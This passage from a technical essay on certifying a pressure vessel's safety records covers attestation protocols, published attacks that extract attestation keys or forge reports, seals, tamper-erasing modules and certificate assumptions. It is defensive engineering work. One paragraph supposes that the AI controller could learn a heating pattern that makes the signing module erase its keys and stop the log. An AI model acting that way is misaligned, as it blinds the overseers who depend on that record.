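A trusted execution environment (TEE) protects against this by isolating the program from the operating system. But an ordinary program outside the TEE has to call the protected program and pass it data. Sasaki and colleagues explain that a malicious caller can change the inputs or outputs, or call functions in the wrong order, while the TEE's report stays valid. They address this with a second program that uses a TPM to measure the caller, but this means the start-up software and the kernel have to be trusted again.

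The vessel has a simpler solution because P1 already signs and numbers its readings. If the program inside the TEE checks the signatures and counters and signs its own output, the caller can delay or withhold a reading but can't change one unnoticed. The program should also use P1's signed times, because many TEEs, as Birkholz and colleagues note, have no clock of their own, and the operator controls the clock outside.

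Small devices often have neither a TPM nor a TEE. *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes SWATT, a method that needs only software. The verifier times the device as it computes a hash of its memory. Modified software would have to redirect each memory access to a saved copy of the original code, which would take longer. The method depends on strict timing assumptions that rarely hold over a network. Hybrid designs add a little hardware, mainly to protect a key, and could suit the chip inside P1 that applies the calibration table.

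*PARseL*, by De Oliveira Nunes, Hwang and colleagues, describes a system between these two sizes, built on the verified seL4 kernel. One small process signs the measurements, and the kernel isolates it from everything else. The system runs on a commodity board without a TEE. Checking and averaging one reading per second takes very little computation, so a board like this would be enough for the vessel's logger. The seL4 kernel is also much easier to trust than an ordinary one.

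### Between the check and the use

A fresh report can contain old measurements. Suppose the logging computer started on 3 January and the certifier sends a random number on 1 June. The TPM signs that number in June, but r₃ still describes the software the computer loaded in January. If an intruder used a bug in March to alter the running program, r₃ still has its January value.

The software can also change just after a check. Birkholz and colleagues accept that this is always possible, and that the verifier can only limit how old a result may be. Suppose the certifier attests the computer at the start of every hour. The operator could restart it with different software at 14:01 and restore the approved version by 14:59. Checking at random times or including a count of restarts in each report would make this riskier for the operator.

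A better defence is to tie the log's signing key to the register. A TPM can seal a key, releasing it only while the register has a specified value. Different software could not then sign any entries between 14:01 and 14:59. But an intruder can copy a key once the TPM has released it into memory. The key should therefore stay inside the TPM, which needs to sign only once a minute and can do so only while the register has the approved value.

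Sealing doesn't stop an intruder who alters the approved program while it runs. Several measures make that harder:

- PARseL loads all its programs at start-up and allows no new ones until the device restarts. It also prevents changes to their code. An intruder can still use a bug to make existing code run in the wrong order.
- Control-flow attestation records the path that a program takes through its code and compares it with the permitted paths. Sadri Sinaki and colleagues adapted one such scheme to run in their verifier.
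- Some Linux systems hash files whenever they load them, not only at start-up. Sasaki and colleagues cite experiments on this method that found five ways to evade it.
- A daily restart removes changes that exist only in memory, although the intruder can use the same bug again.

If a restart takes 40 seconds, 40 readings go missing, and the certificate may have to count those seconds as violations. The builder can avoid this by restarting the plant's two logging computers at different times.

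### A report from another machine

Suppose the operator runs modified software on the logging computer and keeps an identical computer with the approved software in an office. When the certifier sends its random number, the operator forwards it to the office computer and returns that computer's answer. The signature is genuine, the register matches and the number is fresh, but the report describes the office computer instead of the logging computer.

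*TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) proposes a defence for TEEs based on each processor's permanent identifier. The organisation that manages a machine issues a certificate for its processor's identifier, and the verifier rejects any report from a processor with a different identifier. In tests of a prototype, no operation took more than about 8 milliseconds.

Sakurai assumes that the attacker can't touch the organisation's machines. That is reasonable for a bank that rents computers in a guarded data centre, but at the vessel the organisation is the operator, who might be the attacker. The certifier should therefore itself issue the certificate, after inspecting the computer and sealing its case.

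Even then, the operator could move the registered computer to the office and let another one handle the readings, because the certificate identifies the processor but not its location. The controller should therefore accept only values signed by the registered computer. Moving that computer would then gain the operator nothing, because the controller would still have to use its output.

### Attestation joined to encrypted connections

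When the certifier's server connects to the logging computer, it must verify that the attested program is at the other end. TLS, the protocol that secures websites, begins with a handshake in which the two sides agree on keys. Attested TLS adds an attestation report to this process. Researchers have found three kinds of flaw in it, mostly with programs that search a model of the protocol for attacks.

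Slides from the FOSDEM conference (2026) describe a replay attack, in which an attacker reuses an old attestation report. This is possible when the device produces the report before the handshake begins. A random number from the client prevents the attack.

Another flaw lets an attacker divert a connection to a different server. *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* (Sardar, Moustafa and Aura, 2026) examines protocols in which the report replaces the usual certificate of the server's identity. The client learns what software the server runs but not which server it is, so an attacker can redirect the connection to any TEE with the same software. An attacker who breaks into a single TEE anywhere in the world could use it against every such connection. The vessel's builder should therefore keep the ordinary certificate and add the report to it.

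The third flaw is a relay during the handshake. *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful* (Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues, 2026) analysed seven ways of tying the report to the connection. None of them tied it to the keys that encrypt the data afterward, so a client could accept a report from a different machine. The vulnerability received a severity score of 7.5 out of 10. The researchers recommend attestation after the handshake, when the report can depend on a secret that only the two ends of the connection share. The company Privasys switched to this method in September 2026.

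In their model, the attacker can learn a short-lived private key from inside the TEE. Needing this key makes the attack harder than just forwarding messages, but such keys can leak, and a faulty random number generator can make them predictable.

Correct answers from the other end don't rule out such an attack. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) describes a substitute that receives the client's secrets and uses the genuine service to produce the expected response. This matters little for the vessel's readings, which aren't secret and have their own signatures. It would matter if the certifier used such a connection to send the controller the shared key for checking P1's tags, because anyone who received that key could forge readings.

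### What researchers have proved

*Formally-verified Security against Forgery of Remote Attestation using SSProve* (Zain, Mähn and colleagues, 2025) gives the first machine-checked proof that nobody can forge an attestation report. The proof compares two versions of the system. The real version accepts any report with a valid signature, while the ideal version accepts only reports on a list of those the device has signed. If no attacker can tell them apart, no attacker can produce a valid report that the device never signed.

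Zain and colleagues' main theorem is that telling the two versions of attestation apart is no easier than telling apart the corresponding two versions of the signature scheme. Attestation therefore adds no new way to forge. They also prove that the attacker's advantage is exactly zero, but only for a version of the game in which the system signs each message and then checks the signature it has just made, so the proof only needs genuine signatures to be valid. For the version in which the attacker can submit its own signature, they reduced the security of attestation to that of signatures but couldn't prove the signatures secure in their framework.

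The proof also has an acknowledged gap, because the framework provided no way to apply the assumption about genuine signatures where the proof requires it.

Other researchers have verified actual designs. VRASED combines verified hardware and software for the simplest devices, although Zain and colleagues note that part of its security argument was made only on paper. De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues proved that PARseL's attestation code follows its specification, makes no invalid memory accesses, and doesn't reveal its key through timing. A tool then translated the verified code into C while preserving these properties.

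| Work | What it proved | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Zain and colleagues | Forging a report is no easier than forging a signature | No two inputs have the same hash; the software's state never changes |
| De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues | The code that measures and signs is correct | seL4 isolates programs; start-up is secure; only one processor core is active; nobody physically probes the device |
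| Sasaki and colleagues | In a model, the report also covers the program that calls the TEE | Nobody alters the kernel or the measuring program after start-up |

It is an idealisation to assume that no two inputs share a hash, because SHA-256 has more possible inputs than outputs. The assumption that the state never changes is more serious for the vessel, because it rules out tampering such as the intruder's change to the program in March.

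A certifier can't simply combine these results. The theorem from Zain and colleagues is about an abstract protocol, not PARseL's code, and neither proof covers the model of the calling program. All three results also depend on a secret key in hardware that works as designed. Someone who can open the computer may be able to extract that key and sign any report.

### Reference values and updates

Every change to the software changes its hash, so the certifier needs a new reference value for each update. The logging computer's values come from the manufacturer (for the start-up code), the kernel developers, and the engineers who wrote the logging program. The IETF's *Remote ATtestation ProcedureS (rats) Internet Drafts* lists a 2026 draft on this problem, which describes it as unrealistic for every relying party to judge the evidence itself. The heater's switch, for example, can't keep up with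 kernel releases, but it can check one signature on a result from the certifier's server.

As with P1's software, the operator shouldn't be able to approve an update alone. For a change from version 2.3 of the logging program to 2.4, the procedure could be:

1. The developers give the certifier the source code and settings, and the engineers redo any part of the proof that the change affects.
2. The certifier builds the program from the source and checks that it gets the same hash as the developers.
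3. The certifier signs the new reference value and records it in a witnessed log, so that it can't later change the date of its approval.
4. The certifier authorises the log's signing key for the new register value, and the operator restarts the computer with version 2.4.
5. The certifier withdraws the value for version 2.3. Otherwise the operator could go back to a version with a known bug and still pass attestation.

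The operator should switch off automatic updates. In the experiments that Sasaki and colleagues cite, unexpected operating system updates made healthy computers fail attestation. At the vessel, such a failure would also lock the signing key and stop the log.

Urgent repairs are harder. If someone discovers a serious bug in the kernel, no version is both safe and approved until the certifier approves a repair. The certificate should specify what happens in the meantime. For example, the plant could install the repair at once, lower its pressure limit, and treat its readings as unattested until the certifier finishes its review.

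### When a vendor's service stops

Attestation can also fail because the verifier is unavailable. In the architecture Birkholz and colleagues describe, a relying party doesn't accept a device until it has a good result, so the heater's switch would keep the heater off. This protects the vessel but stops production whenever the verifier goes down. If each result stays valid for a day, a short outage doesn't stop production, but modified software could run for up to a day before the switch reacts.

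The certifier should run its own verifier instead of depending on a cloud service. It should also keep copies of the manufacturer's certificates, the revocation lists and all past reference values, so that it can still check an attestation report from 2026 after the manufacturer closes.

New reports are a bigger problem. Sakurai notes that a TEE's attestation keys change with every update to its trusted components. If the manufacturer has stopped issuing certificates by then, the updated computer's new key will have no certificate.

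Birkholz and colleagues describe an alternative in which the verifier stores the device's own public key and trusts that one device directly. The certifier could enrol the logging computer's key on site, as it did for P1, and PARseL supports this arrangement. The certifier could then check new reports without the manufacturer's help, but it would no longer receive repairs or warnings about flaws in the chip. The certificate should therefore require the operator to replace the hardware by a set date, no later than the end of the manufacturer's support.

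## Physical attacks on attested hardware

Every attestation report depends on a secret key inside the machine that produces it. The vessel's logging computer is in the operator's cabinet, and the operator's engineers can unlock the cabinet and have the administrator's password. The certifier wants attestation because it doesn't trust the operator, but this access makes attestation weakest against the operator.

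If the operator extracts the attestation key, it can run the program that averages ten readings but sign a report containing the approved program's hash and the certifier's fresh random number. The report will pass every check the certifier makes.

### What TEE.fail obtained

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues showed in *TEE.fail* that such a key can be extracted with equipment costing less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the cost of such equipment at around $170,000. They attacked the TEEs in Intel and AMD server processors, assuming an attacker who can open the machine and control its operating system. Their device sits between a memory module and its slot and observes the traffic between memory and processor. They consider it within reach of a hobbyist buying second-hand parts. A news report quoted by Schneier (2025) in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* says the attack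 takes three minutes. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an engineer whose company uses TEEs, says it takes about 15.

The processor encrypts everything it sends to memory, but equal data at the same address always produces equal ciphertext. If a program stores either "open" or "closed" for a relief valve at one address, an observer sees two ciphertexts and can tell when the valve changes state without decrypting anything. When a program computes a signature, the values it fetches from memory depend on its secret key, so repeated ciphertexts can reveal the key.

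Intel's earlier trusted execution environment for personal computers mixed a value that changed with every write into the encryption, so writing the same data twice produced different ciphertext. Intel dropped this on servers to raise protected memory from 512 MB to 1 TB.

Chuang and colleagues obtained different things from the three manufacturers' products:

- **Intel.** They extracted the key that certifies a machine's attestation keys. The machine had every available update, and its status was "UpToDate", Intel's highest trust level. With this key they could sign any report for Intel's two TEEs, SGX and TDX, on a computer with no TEE protection at all. According to the essay, one forged report contained nonsensical measurements and still passed at the highest level.
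- **AMD.** They extracted signing keys from a cryptographic library running inside the newest version of AMD's TEE, SEV-SNP. These keys belonged to the protected program. They were not AMD's attestation keys.
- **Nvidia.** They used forged Intel reports to present another computer's Nvidia attestation as their own. They could then run AI workloads without protection and still pass Nvidia's check.

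The AMD result shows that better protection for attestation keys wouldn't be enough. If the vessel's logging program keeps its own signing key in a TEE, the operator could extract that key and sign false averages. P1's readings would still be safe from forgery, because P1's key is in the sensor and never enters the logging computer.

### Related attacks, from 2020 to 2026

The $170,000 estimate comes from a 2020 attack that Lee, Jung and colleagues described in *An Off-Chip Attack on Hardware Enclaves via the Memory Bus*. They observed which memory addresses a protected program used, but not the data itself.

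Two cheaper attacks appeared a few weeks before TEE.fail, both against machines with an older type of memory. One of them, WireTap, also observes encrypted memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reports that it broke SGX attestation in under 45 minutes with less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics. The article adds that the researchers used a forged report to join a blockchain's test network and receive its shared secret.

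Battering RAM makes two of the processor's memory addresses lead to the same physical location. The device used in the attack costs less than 50 euros, according to KU Leuven, where part of the research team works. The team published a related attack in 2024, which Intel and AMD fixed in software, but Battering RAM works despite those fixes.

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, May 2026) describes an attack on AMD's first processors with SEV-SNP. These processors derive their attestation keys from a root secret by repeated hashing, with more repetitions for older firmware, so someone who steals an old key can't compute a newer one. Shen and Qin extracted the root secret using only software, without physical access, so they could forge a report for any firmware version. The attacker must have full control of the host computer and be able to replace its stored firmware. The vessel's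 operator can do both without opening the case, so a seal on the case would not prevent the attack.

| Attack | Access | Cost of equipment | What it obtained |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lee and colleagues, 2020 | Physical | About $170,000 | The pattern of memory use |
| WireTap, 2025 | Physical | Under $1,000 | SGX attestation keys |
| Battering RAM, 2025 | Physical | Under €50 | Reading and writing of SGX memory |
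| TEE.fail, 2025 | Physical, plus control of the operating system | Under $1,000 | Intel attestation keys; program keys on AMD |
| Shen and Qin, 2026 | Software only | No special equipment | The root secret for AMD attestation keys |

A weaker claim from 2026 came from a researcher who said he had extracted an SGX key from an Intel Gemini Lake machine. Intel (2026) concluded that he had physical access to test machines without the latest protections, and that the flaws involved dated back as far as 2017. That is less reassuring for a certifier than for a company that maintains its own computers, because the vessel's operator decides which updates to install.

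### What the manufacturers exclude

Intel (2025) considers WireTap and Battering RAM outside the protection it offers and cites a 2021 publication that had already set this boundary. Against attackers with physical access, Intel's memory encryption gives limited confidentiality and no protection against altered or replayed data. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on the newer attack. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) announces no mitigations, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

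Schneier objects that physical access is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". The manufacturers' position makes sense for a cloud customer who worries about a provider's software and remote administrators but can rely on its guards to prevent physical attacks. However, Chuang and colleagues found that many applications use TEEs specifically to avoid trusting the operator. The vessel's certificate would rely on TEEs for the same reason, so Schneier's objection is correct here.

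The marketing makes the exclusion of physical attacks easy to miss. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports assurances from Intel, AMD and Nvidia that data stay safe even if an attacker fully controls the operating system, and criticises exaggerated promises by both large and small companies.

Intel claims, roughly, that TDX protects a program if nobody physically attacks the hardware. Suppose the vessel's certificate contains the sentence "The logging program runs in Intel TDX, and its attestation status is UpToDate" without this condition. A reader will probably conclude that the operator can't alter the program, which is more than Intel claims. As with the sensor that had drifted by 1.6 bar, if the condition is false, the manufacturer's claim is still correct but useless for this vessel.

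An attestation status of "UpToDate" doesn't show that a machine is protected against these physical attacks. It means that the machine has the available updates, and Intel has told Chuang and colleagues that no update can change the encryption hardware. A routine search for known vulnerabilities might also miss WireTap and Battering RAM, because Intel didn't plan to assign them a CVE, the public identifier that such searches normally use. The certifier therefore has to read the manufacturer's threat model and decide whether it covers the operator.

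### What newer processors change

Intel recommends one hardware option against Battering RAM, a memory mode described in a technical paper (Intel, 2025). The mode uses a secret key to compute a check value for each line of memory and stores the value with the line. If someone alters the line or moves it to another address, the check fails. Intel offers this mode on its fifth-generation Xeon and some Xeon 6 processors.

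Intel's list of processors that TEE.fail concerns includes the same two families. The check value reveals changes, but it doesn't hide repeated ciphertexts. It is also computed without a counter, so an old line put back with its old check value would presumably pass. Fortanix reported a possible replay attack, and Intel placed that outside its scope too.

The mode reduces reliability because the check value takes up space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes. The vessel's builder has to weigh the risk of a deliberate attack against the risk of ordinary memory errors, and a single wrong bit can permanently ruin a log. Sakurai concludes that waiting for a robust hardware fix is unrealistic as of 2026.

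A TPM does not rule out physical attacks. In many computers it is a separate chip that receives its measurements over circuit-board wires that the operator can reach.

### Guarded rooms and seals

If the hardware can't resist someone with physical access, another party has to keep that person away. The essay treats custody as a third layer beside encryption and attestation. It describes Google's data centres, which have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control. An attacker there would have to bring in equipment, install it on a live machine and retrieve the results, and several people would know about it, whereas one engineer could do all of this alone on the vessel.

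The builder could therefore move the logging computer to a data centre that the operator doesn't control. P1's signatures and counter would protect the readings on the way, and the fallback would turn off the heater if someone cut the cable. This assumes that the data centre's staff don't cooperate with the operator, the assumption that failed when Chinese cities gave contracts to the firms monitoring their air.

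Relying on a guarded room to prevent physical attacks largely means giving up on trusted execution environments (TEEs) and trusting the cloud companies. Attestation is still useful there because it can reveal a wrong software version or, after a restart, a program that an intruder has altered. It no longer has to resist a person with a soldering iron, a protection the manufacturers never promised.

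Sealing the computer's case is a cheaper defense. The certifier then assumes that nobody can open the case without damaging the seal, that nobody can replace the seal with a copy, and that an inspector will check it. Inspecting the inside of the machine isn't enough, because a stolen key keeps working after the attacker has removed their equipment. The seal is evidence that the key is still secret only if it has stayed intact since the certifier enrolled the machine.

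If inspections are 90 days apart and the inspector finds a broken seal, up to 129,600 of the log's once-a-minute signatures can no longer serve as evidence about the software. The inspector can limit the damage from an unnoticed theft by resetting the machine's identity at each visit. On Intel machines, according to the essay, a factory reset creates a new platform identifier, and an endorsement of the old identifier no longer applies. The certifier then endorses the new identifier on the spot.

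### Registered machines and endorsements

If a verifier accepts any genuine Intel processor, an attacker could buy a used server, extract its key at home and forge a report for the vessel. Registering the vessel's chip prevents this, because the manufacturer's certificate links each attestation key to one chip. As Sakurai explains, a key stolen from another machine can't produce a report with the registered chip's identifier.

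Registering a machine doesn't help if its operator steals the key from it. Each scheme for endorsing machines therefore also depends on who has access to them.

| Scheme | Who vouches for the machine | What it assumes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AMD's loaded keys | A cloud provider registered with AMD | The provider guards its machines |
| Intel's ownership endorsement | A signer who names the owner | The owner is honest and guards the machine |
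| TEE Anchor | Any organisation, with its own certificates | Nobody hostile can touch the organisation's machines |
| Proof of Cloud registry | Several organisations jointly | Their witnesses saw the right machine in the right place |

*A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed statement that a particular machine belongs to a named owner. The signer need not be the owner. The technical check doesn't depend on the owner's name, so an endorsement that truthfully names the vessel's operator would pass. The certifier decides separately whether that owner is acceptable.

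Intel's tool gives these endorsements a lifetime of five years by default. If the operator sold the computer after two years, the buyer would have a validly endorsed machine for three more. Bronk and colleagues recommend short lifetimes. For the vessel, an endorsement should expire shortly after the next inspection is due, so that it lapses if the inspection is missed.

TEE Anchor, Sakurai's scheme from September 2026, works with TEEs from several manufacturers and lets the endorsing organisation withdraw a certificate without waiting for the manufacturer to act. This would help a certifier who finds a broken seal. Sakurai leaves physical security out of scope, including poor management and a compromised supply chain, so the endorsing organisation still has to address it. If the certifier endorses a machine that the operator houses, it relies entirely on the seal for physical security between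 inspections.

Some schemes also try to establish a machine's location. *Proof of Cloud* (2025) describes a design that links a TEE's report to a TPM in the same host, and the cloud provider issues a certificate for the TPM. Sakurai objects that the TPM adds weaknesses and takes 300 to 550 milliseconds per report. For a vessel that needs a report once a minute, the added weaknesses would matter but the delay wouldn't. An alliance, also called Proof of Cloud, sends people to verify where particular processors are. When the essay appeared, nobody could yet query the alliance's public registry.

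Chuang and colleagues demonstrated attacks on blockchain services that handle millions of dollars. According to the essay, every network that published a response either already had controls beyond requiring a valid attestation report or added some. Certifiers should take at least the same precautions when they rely on attestation for a vessel that can burst.

### A second copy of the program

The vessel has an advantage over many of these services because its readings aren't secret. According to the essay, secrets become less safe as more parties hold them, while correctness becomes easier to protect. If several parties run the same program, one honest party is enough to expose a wrong result.

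Recomputing the averages from P1's signed readings reveals a wrong average only afterward. To catch the error before the heater comes on, the certifier can run its own live copy of the logging program, and the heater's switch can require the results from both computers to match.

Running a second copy of the program works only if both copies receive the same readings and the program always gives the same output for the same input. The copies can use P1's counter to confirm that their readings match. Consistent output is easy to arrange for a program that computes an average but may be harder for an AI controller, because small differences in arithmetic between two processors can change its output. A second copy also can't reveal that someone has wired the heater directly to the mains. Where the program is simple enough, a second copy seems a better investment than a more expensive TEE in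 the operator's cabinet.

### Modules that erase their keys

Some keys, including P1's, have to stay with the operator. The best available protection for them is a module that erases its keys when someone tries to open it. FIPS 140-3, the US standard for devices and programs that hold cryptographic keys, published by NIST in 2019, has four levels of physical security.

| Level | Main physical requirement | What it means for a key at the vessel |
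| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Ordinary production-grade parts | Nothing stops or reveals an attempt to open the device |
| 2 | Seals, coatings or locks that show tampering | An inspector may notice, but the thief still has the key |
| 3 | A strong enclosure, and erasure when someone opens a cover or door | Security depends on the walls if the thief avoids the cover |
| 4 | An envelope that detects penetration from any direction and erases the keys at once | The thief has to defeat the detection itself |

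At Level 4, tamper detection must work even without outside power, so the module needs a battery or equivalent. The module must also react to voltages and temperatures outside its normal range, which could otherwise interfere with the erasure. Even at this level, the standard requires a very high probability of detection rather than certainty.

A certificate that cites only "a FIPS 140-3 validated module" has the same flaw as one that cites a TEE without its exclusions, because the module might be at Level 1. The certificate should give the module's level for physical security. The overall level can understate physical protection because it is the lowest of the module's levels in several areas.

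For the vessel, Level 4 is the natural choice for the key that signs the log, and Level 3 is the minimum. The module should also run the small program that checks and averages the readings, so that the operator can't alter the average before the module signs it. Ordinary servers are hard to protect this way because their memory is outside the processor and needs cooling. A program that handles one reading per second needs little memory, so it can fit inside a protected module.

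P1 is harder to enclose because its housing is hot, its diaphragm has to touch the gas, and an envelope around the electronics needs openings for the signal. The builder might put only the converter and signing chip inside the envelope and leave the wire from the transducer outside. Someone could then alter the signal on that wire without triggering an erasure, so the comparison with temperature and inflow would still be necessary.

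### Can anyone prove that a box detects tampering?

Tegmark and Omohundro, who called for provably valid sensors, also propose formal models of tamper detection. They aim to prove that a device will erase its keys before an attacker can read them, instead of relying on a laboratory's failed attempt to open it.

Such a proof is possible for a stated class of attacks. Suppose a wire mesh with 0.5 mm gaps surrounds the signing chip, and the key is 10 mm behind the mesh. The class consists of solid tools wider than 0.5 mm that move at no more than 1 metre per second.

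1. A tool wider than the gap has to cut or displace a wire.
2. The circuit detects this within 1 millisecond.
3. It erases the key within another 2 milliseconds.
4. The tool needs at least 10 milliseconds to reach the key.

The key is erased at least 7 milliseconds before the tool arrives. Engineers would still have to establish each figure, but an inspector can measure the gaps and test the response time on a spare copy, which makes these much better questions than whether the box is secure.

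The theorem does not cover attacks that use a thinner tool, an X-ray beam, or cold that slows the erasure. Engineers can add a finer mesh or a temperature sensor and prove a new theorem that covers some of these attacks. Proving that the box resists every physically possible attack would require a model of all such attacks. The model would have to describe how every arrangement of matter and energy outside the box affects the inside, for the box as the factory actually built it. It would also have to cover everything that leaves the box, since an attacker like the one in TEE.fail learns the key by observing signals. Nobody has such a model, and it is hard to see how anyone could show that a proposed one was complete.

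The class should be defined by a physical quantity, such as a tool's width or a beam's energy. A class defined by the attacker's budget would have become outdated. A designer in 2020 might reasonably have excluded attackers with less than $100,000, but five years later the cost of observing a server's memory had fallen by a factor of about 170.

Researchers are also working on chips that store no key. Such a chip regenerates its key from tiny variations in its silicon, which probing tends to destroy. The essay describes this as a multi-year research programme. A reader objected to its claim that extraction would be physically impossible and suggested "intended to make extraction infeasible under stated assumptions". The author agreed and changed the text. A certificate should use the reader's wording for any tamper-detecting module and then list the assumptions.

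### Erasure as a way to stop the plant

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that someone can trigger the erasure deliberately to stop a system from working. A vandal could erase the key in the vessel's module by drilling into the case, without needing to extract it. The heater's switch would then reject every command because none would have a valid signature.

For this vessel, that is mostly a commercial loss, because turning off the heater and the feed is safe. A process that needs active cooling would be different. The builder should ensure that nothing needed to reach a safe state, such as the relief valve or a cooling pump, depends on a key that an attacker can erase.

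The operator might also trigger an erasure to avoid recording unfavorable readings. The certificate should therefore treat readings missing after an erasure like any other missing readings. Erasing the private key doesn't affect older entries, because the certifier checks those with the public key.

The AI controller could cause an erasure too. A Level 4 module may erase its keys or shut down when it gets too hot, and the controller could learn that a certain heating pattern makes the readings stop. The module should be in another room, on a separate cooling system, to isolate it from the controller. A second module with its own key, in a different part of the plant, would keep the log running until the certifier can enrol a replacement.

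## Writing the remaining assumptions into the certificate

Even with seals, a second set of instruments and a module that erases its keys, someone could produce a false record of the vessel's pressure. The certificate therefore has to give the conditions under which its claim that the gas stays below 10 bar is true, written so that a reader can check whether they still hold.

### The claim and its conditions

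Zhao gives a test for whether anyone can check such a statement. Before anyone reaches a verdict, the parties must fix the policy and its version, the actions and period the claim covers, the records that would settle it and who writes them, and the rule for deciding. The auditor must also be able to obtain those records. The test comes from accounting, where a practitioner asks whether suitable criteria and evidence exist before accepting an engagement. "Our agent is safe" fails the test, and "A person approves every external email" passes only after Zhao narrows it to emails with attachments, in one month, under version 3 of a written policy.

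"The vessel is safe" needs the same treatment. Its certificate could read:

> From 1 January to 31 December 2027, the gas in this vessel stays below 10 bar, provided that:
>
> 1. the pressure rises by at most 0.4 bar per second, and stops rising once the heater and the feed are off;
> 2. the fallback turns both off within one second of a missing reading;
> 3. the eight record assumptions hold.

For this certificate, the engineers have lowered the limit on recorded pressure from 9.0 to 8.6 bar. P1 may read up to 0.5 bar low, so the gas is at 9.1 bar or less when P1 gives a reading within the limit. If the next reading never arrives, the heater and the feed stay on for at most two seconds, which adds up to 0.8 bar and brings the gas to at most 9.9 bar.

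The certificate is about the future, but at the end of each month the certifier can use the records of what has happened to reach one of Zhao's three verdicts. An authentic reading of 10.5 bar or more contradicts the claim, because the gas was then at 10 bar or above. A reading of 8.9 bar doesn't contradict the claim, but the proof rules out such a reading for the approved software, so at least one of the conditions has failed.

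If readings are missing and no second record covers the gap, the month is undecidable. Zhao argues that reporting a violation would then be an error, because something missing from the record may still have happened. However, the certificate can require the certifier to apply the same consequences as for a violation, while reporting the month as undecidable and naming the missing record. Otherwise the operator would benefit from losing bad readings.

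### One row per assumption

The table details the third condition. Its third column lists attackers the certificate doesn't cover. If one of them appears, the claim may be false even if everyone followed the procedures.

| Assumption | Evidence | Attacker not covered | Who vouches | Recheck | Lapses | If it fails |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | Calibration; comparison with temperature and inflow | Someone who makes P1 read 0.6 to 1.2 bar low, or deceives two instruments at once | Calibration laboratory that the certifier hires | Comparison every second, calibration yearly | 12 months after calibration | Heater and feed go off; readings since the last good check count as missing |
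| Origin | Key enrolled on site; sealed mounting | Someone who moves P1 and restores the seal | Certifier's inspector | Every 90 days | 100 days after an inspection | Readings since the last inspection count as missing |
| Integrity | Checkpoints signed by three of four witnesses | An operator with two dishonest witnesses | The witnesses | Every minute | After 5 minutes without a checkpoint | Readings after the last good checkpoint count as missing |
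| Completeness | P1's counter; gauge with a maximum pointer | Someone who drops readings and also resets the gauge | Certifier, who reads the gauge | Counter daily, gauge weekly | 8 days after a gauge reading | Fallback acts; unresolved gaps count against the operator |
| Timing | P1's signed time, compared with two other clocks | Someone who shifts all three clocks together | A witness that runs one of the clocks | Every reading | When a technician replaces a clock | Late readings count as missing |
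| Software identity | Attestation; certifier's own copy of the program | Someone who changes the software on both computers | Certifier and chip manufacturer | At random, about once an hour | At any update, or when the manufacturer's support ends | Heater's switch rejects commands |
| Key secrecy | Keys created inside P1 and a Level 4 module; seals | A laboratory with days of undisturbed access | Testing laboratory; inspector for the seals | Every 90 days; monthly search for new attacks | 100 days after an inspection, or when a cheaper attack appears | Certifier revokes the key the same day |
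| Separation | List of cables, ports and permissions; heater test | A controller that finds a physical route nobody tested | Plant's safety engineer and the certifier | After every change to wiring, software or the AI model | At any such change | Certifier suspends the certificate; the fallback controller takes over |

Filling in the third column shows a gap in the accuracy row. The comparison with temperature and inflow can miss an error of up to 1.2 bar, but the derivation allows only 0.6. If an attacker made P1 read 1 bar low and a reading then went missing, the gas could reach 8.6 + 1.0 + 0.8 = 10.4 bar. A table that listed only the evidence would not have shown this gap, because the comparison is usually a good check.

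The calculation should also include small tolerances. If the clocks may disagree by 0.1 seconds, the gas pressure can rise by another 0.04 bar, which brings the peak to 9.94 bar.

The same figures appear outside the certificate. Zou warns that simulations, runtime monitors and safety cases may each encode a different interpretation of uncertainty or operating limits. If the laboratory's checklist still passes sensors with an error of 0.8 bar, P1 could pass its calibration and the gas could still reach 8.6 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 10.2 bar. Each row should have a number that the proof, the monitor's settings and the checklist all cite, so that anyone who changes a figure in one place can find it in the others.

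### Lapse, suspension and withdrawal

The certificate is valid for a year only if people keep renewing the assumptions listed in its rows. If nobody inspects the seals after 1 January, the assumptions about origin and key secrecy lapse after 100 days, and so does the claim that depends on them.

Automatic expiry is safer than revocation, which the checking tools ignored in Nikon's case. The heater's switch can store an expiry date and act on it without receiving a message. The certifier may also be slow to act against a customer, so the triggers should be things outsiders can see, such as a date, a missing checkpoint or a published attack.

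The failure of one assumption should affect only what depended on it. A five-minute gap in the checkpoints affects a few hundred readings, but a failure of separation can undermine the other seven assumptions, so the certifier has to suspend the whole certificate.

Suspension is suitable when a new check can restore the assumption, for example when an inspector arrives two weeks late and finds every seal intact. The certifier should withdraw the certificate when the evidence shows that an assumption was false and nobody can tell for how long.

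The main objection to automatic expiry is that it stops production for administrative reasons, which gives everyone an incentive to extend the dates. The certificate can reduce this incentive by setting in advance a lower limit at which the plant may keep operating. For example, after a missed inspection the plant could run at a recorded pressure of 7 bar for two weeks. This doesn't guarantee safety if a key is stolen, since a forger can report any value, but it leaves more room for ordinary errors until the inspector arrives.

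### Failure rates for accidental faults

A certificate could also state how likely its conditions are to fail. A regulator can set a limit on that likelihood, and Dalrymple and colleagues want society to be able to do this for AI systems. They give bridges as a comparison. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, but a deeper theory of engineering later brought the rate below 0.4 percent per decade.

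Their bound of (1 − ε)ⁿ, where ε limits the chance that the world model is wrong at any one step, comes from multiplying the chances of getting through each of the n steps. For the vessel, with ε at 10⁻⁹ per reading:

- Over one year, the chance of failure can reach 3.1 percent.
- Over twenty years, the chance of failure can reach 47 percent.
- To keep it below 0.1 percent for one year, ε has to be about 3 × 10⁻¹¹.

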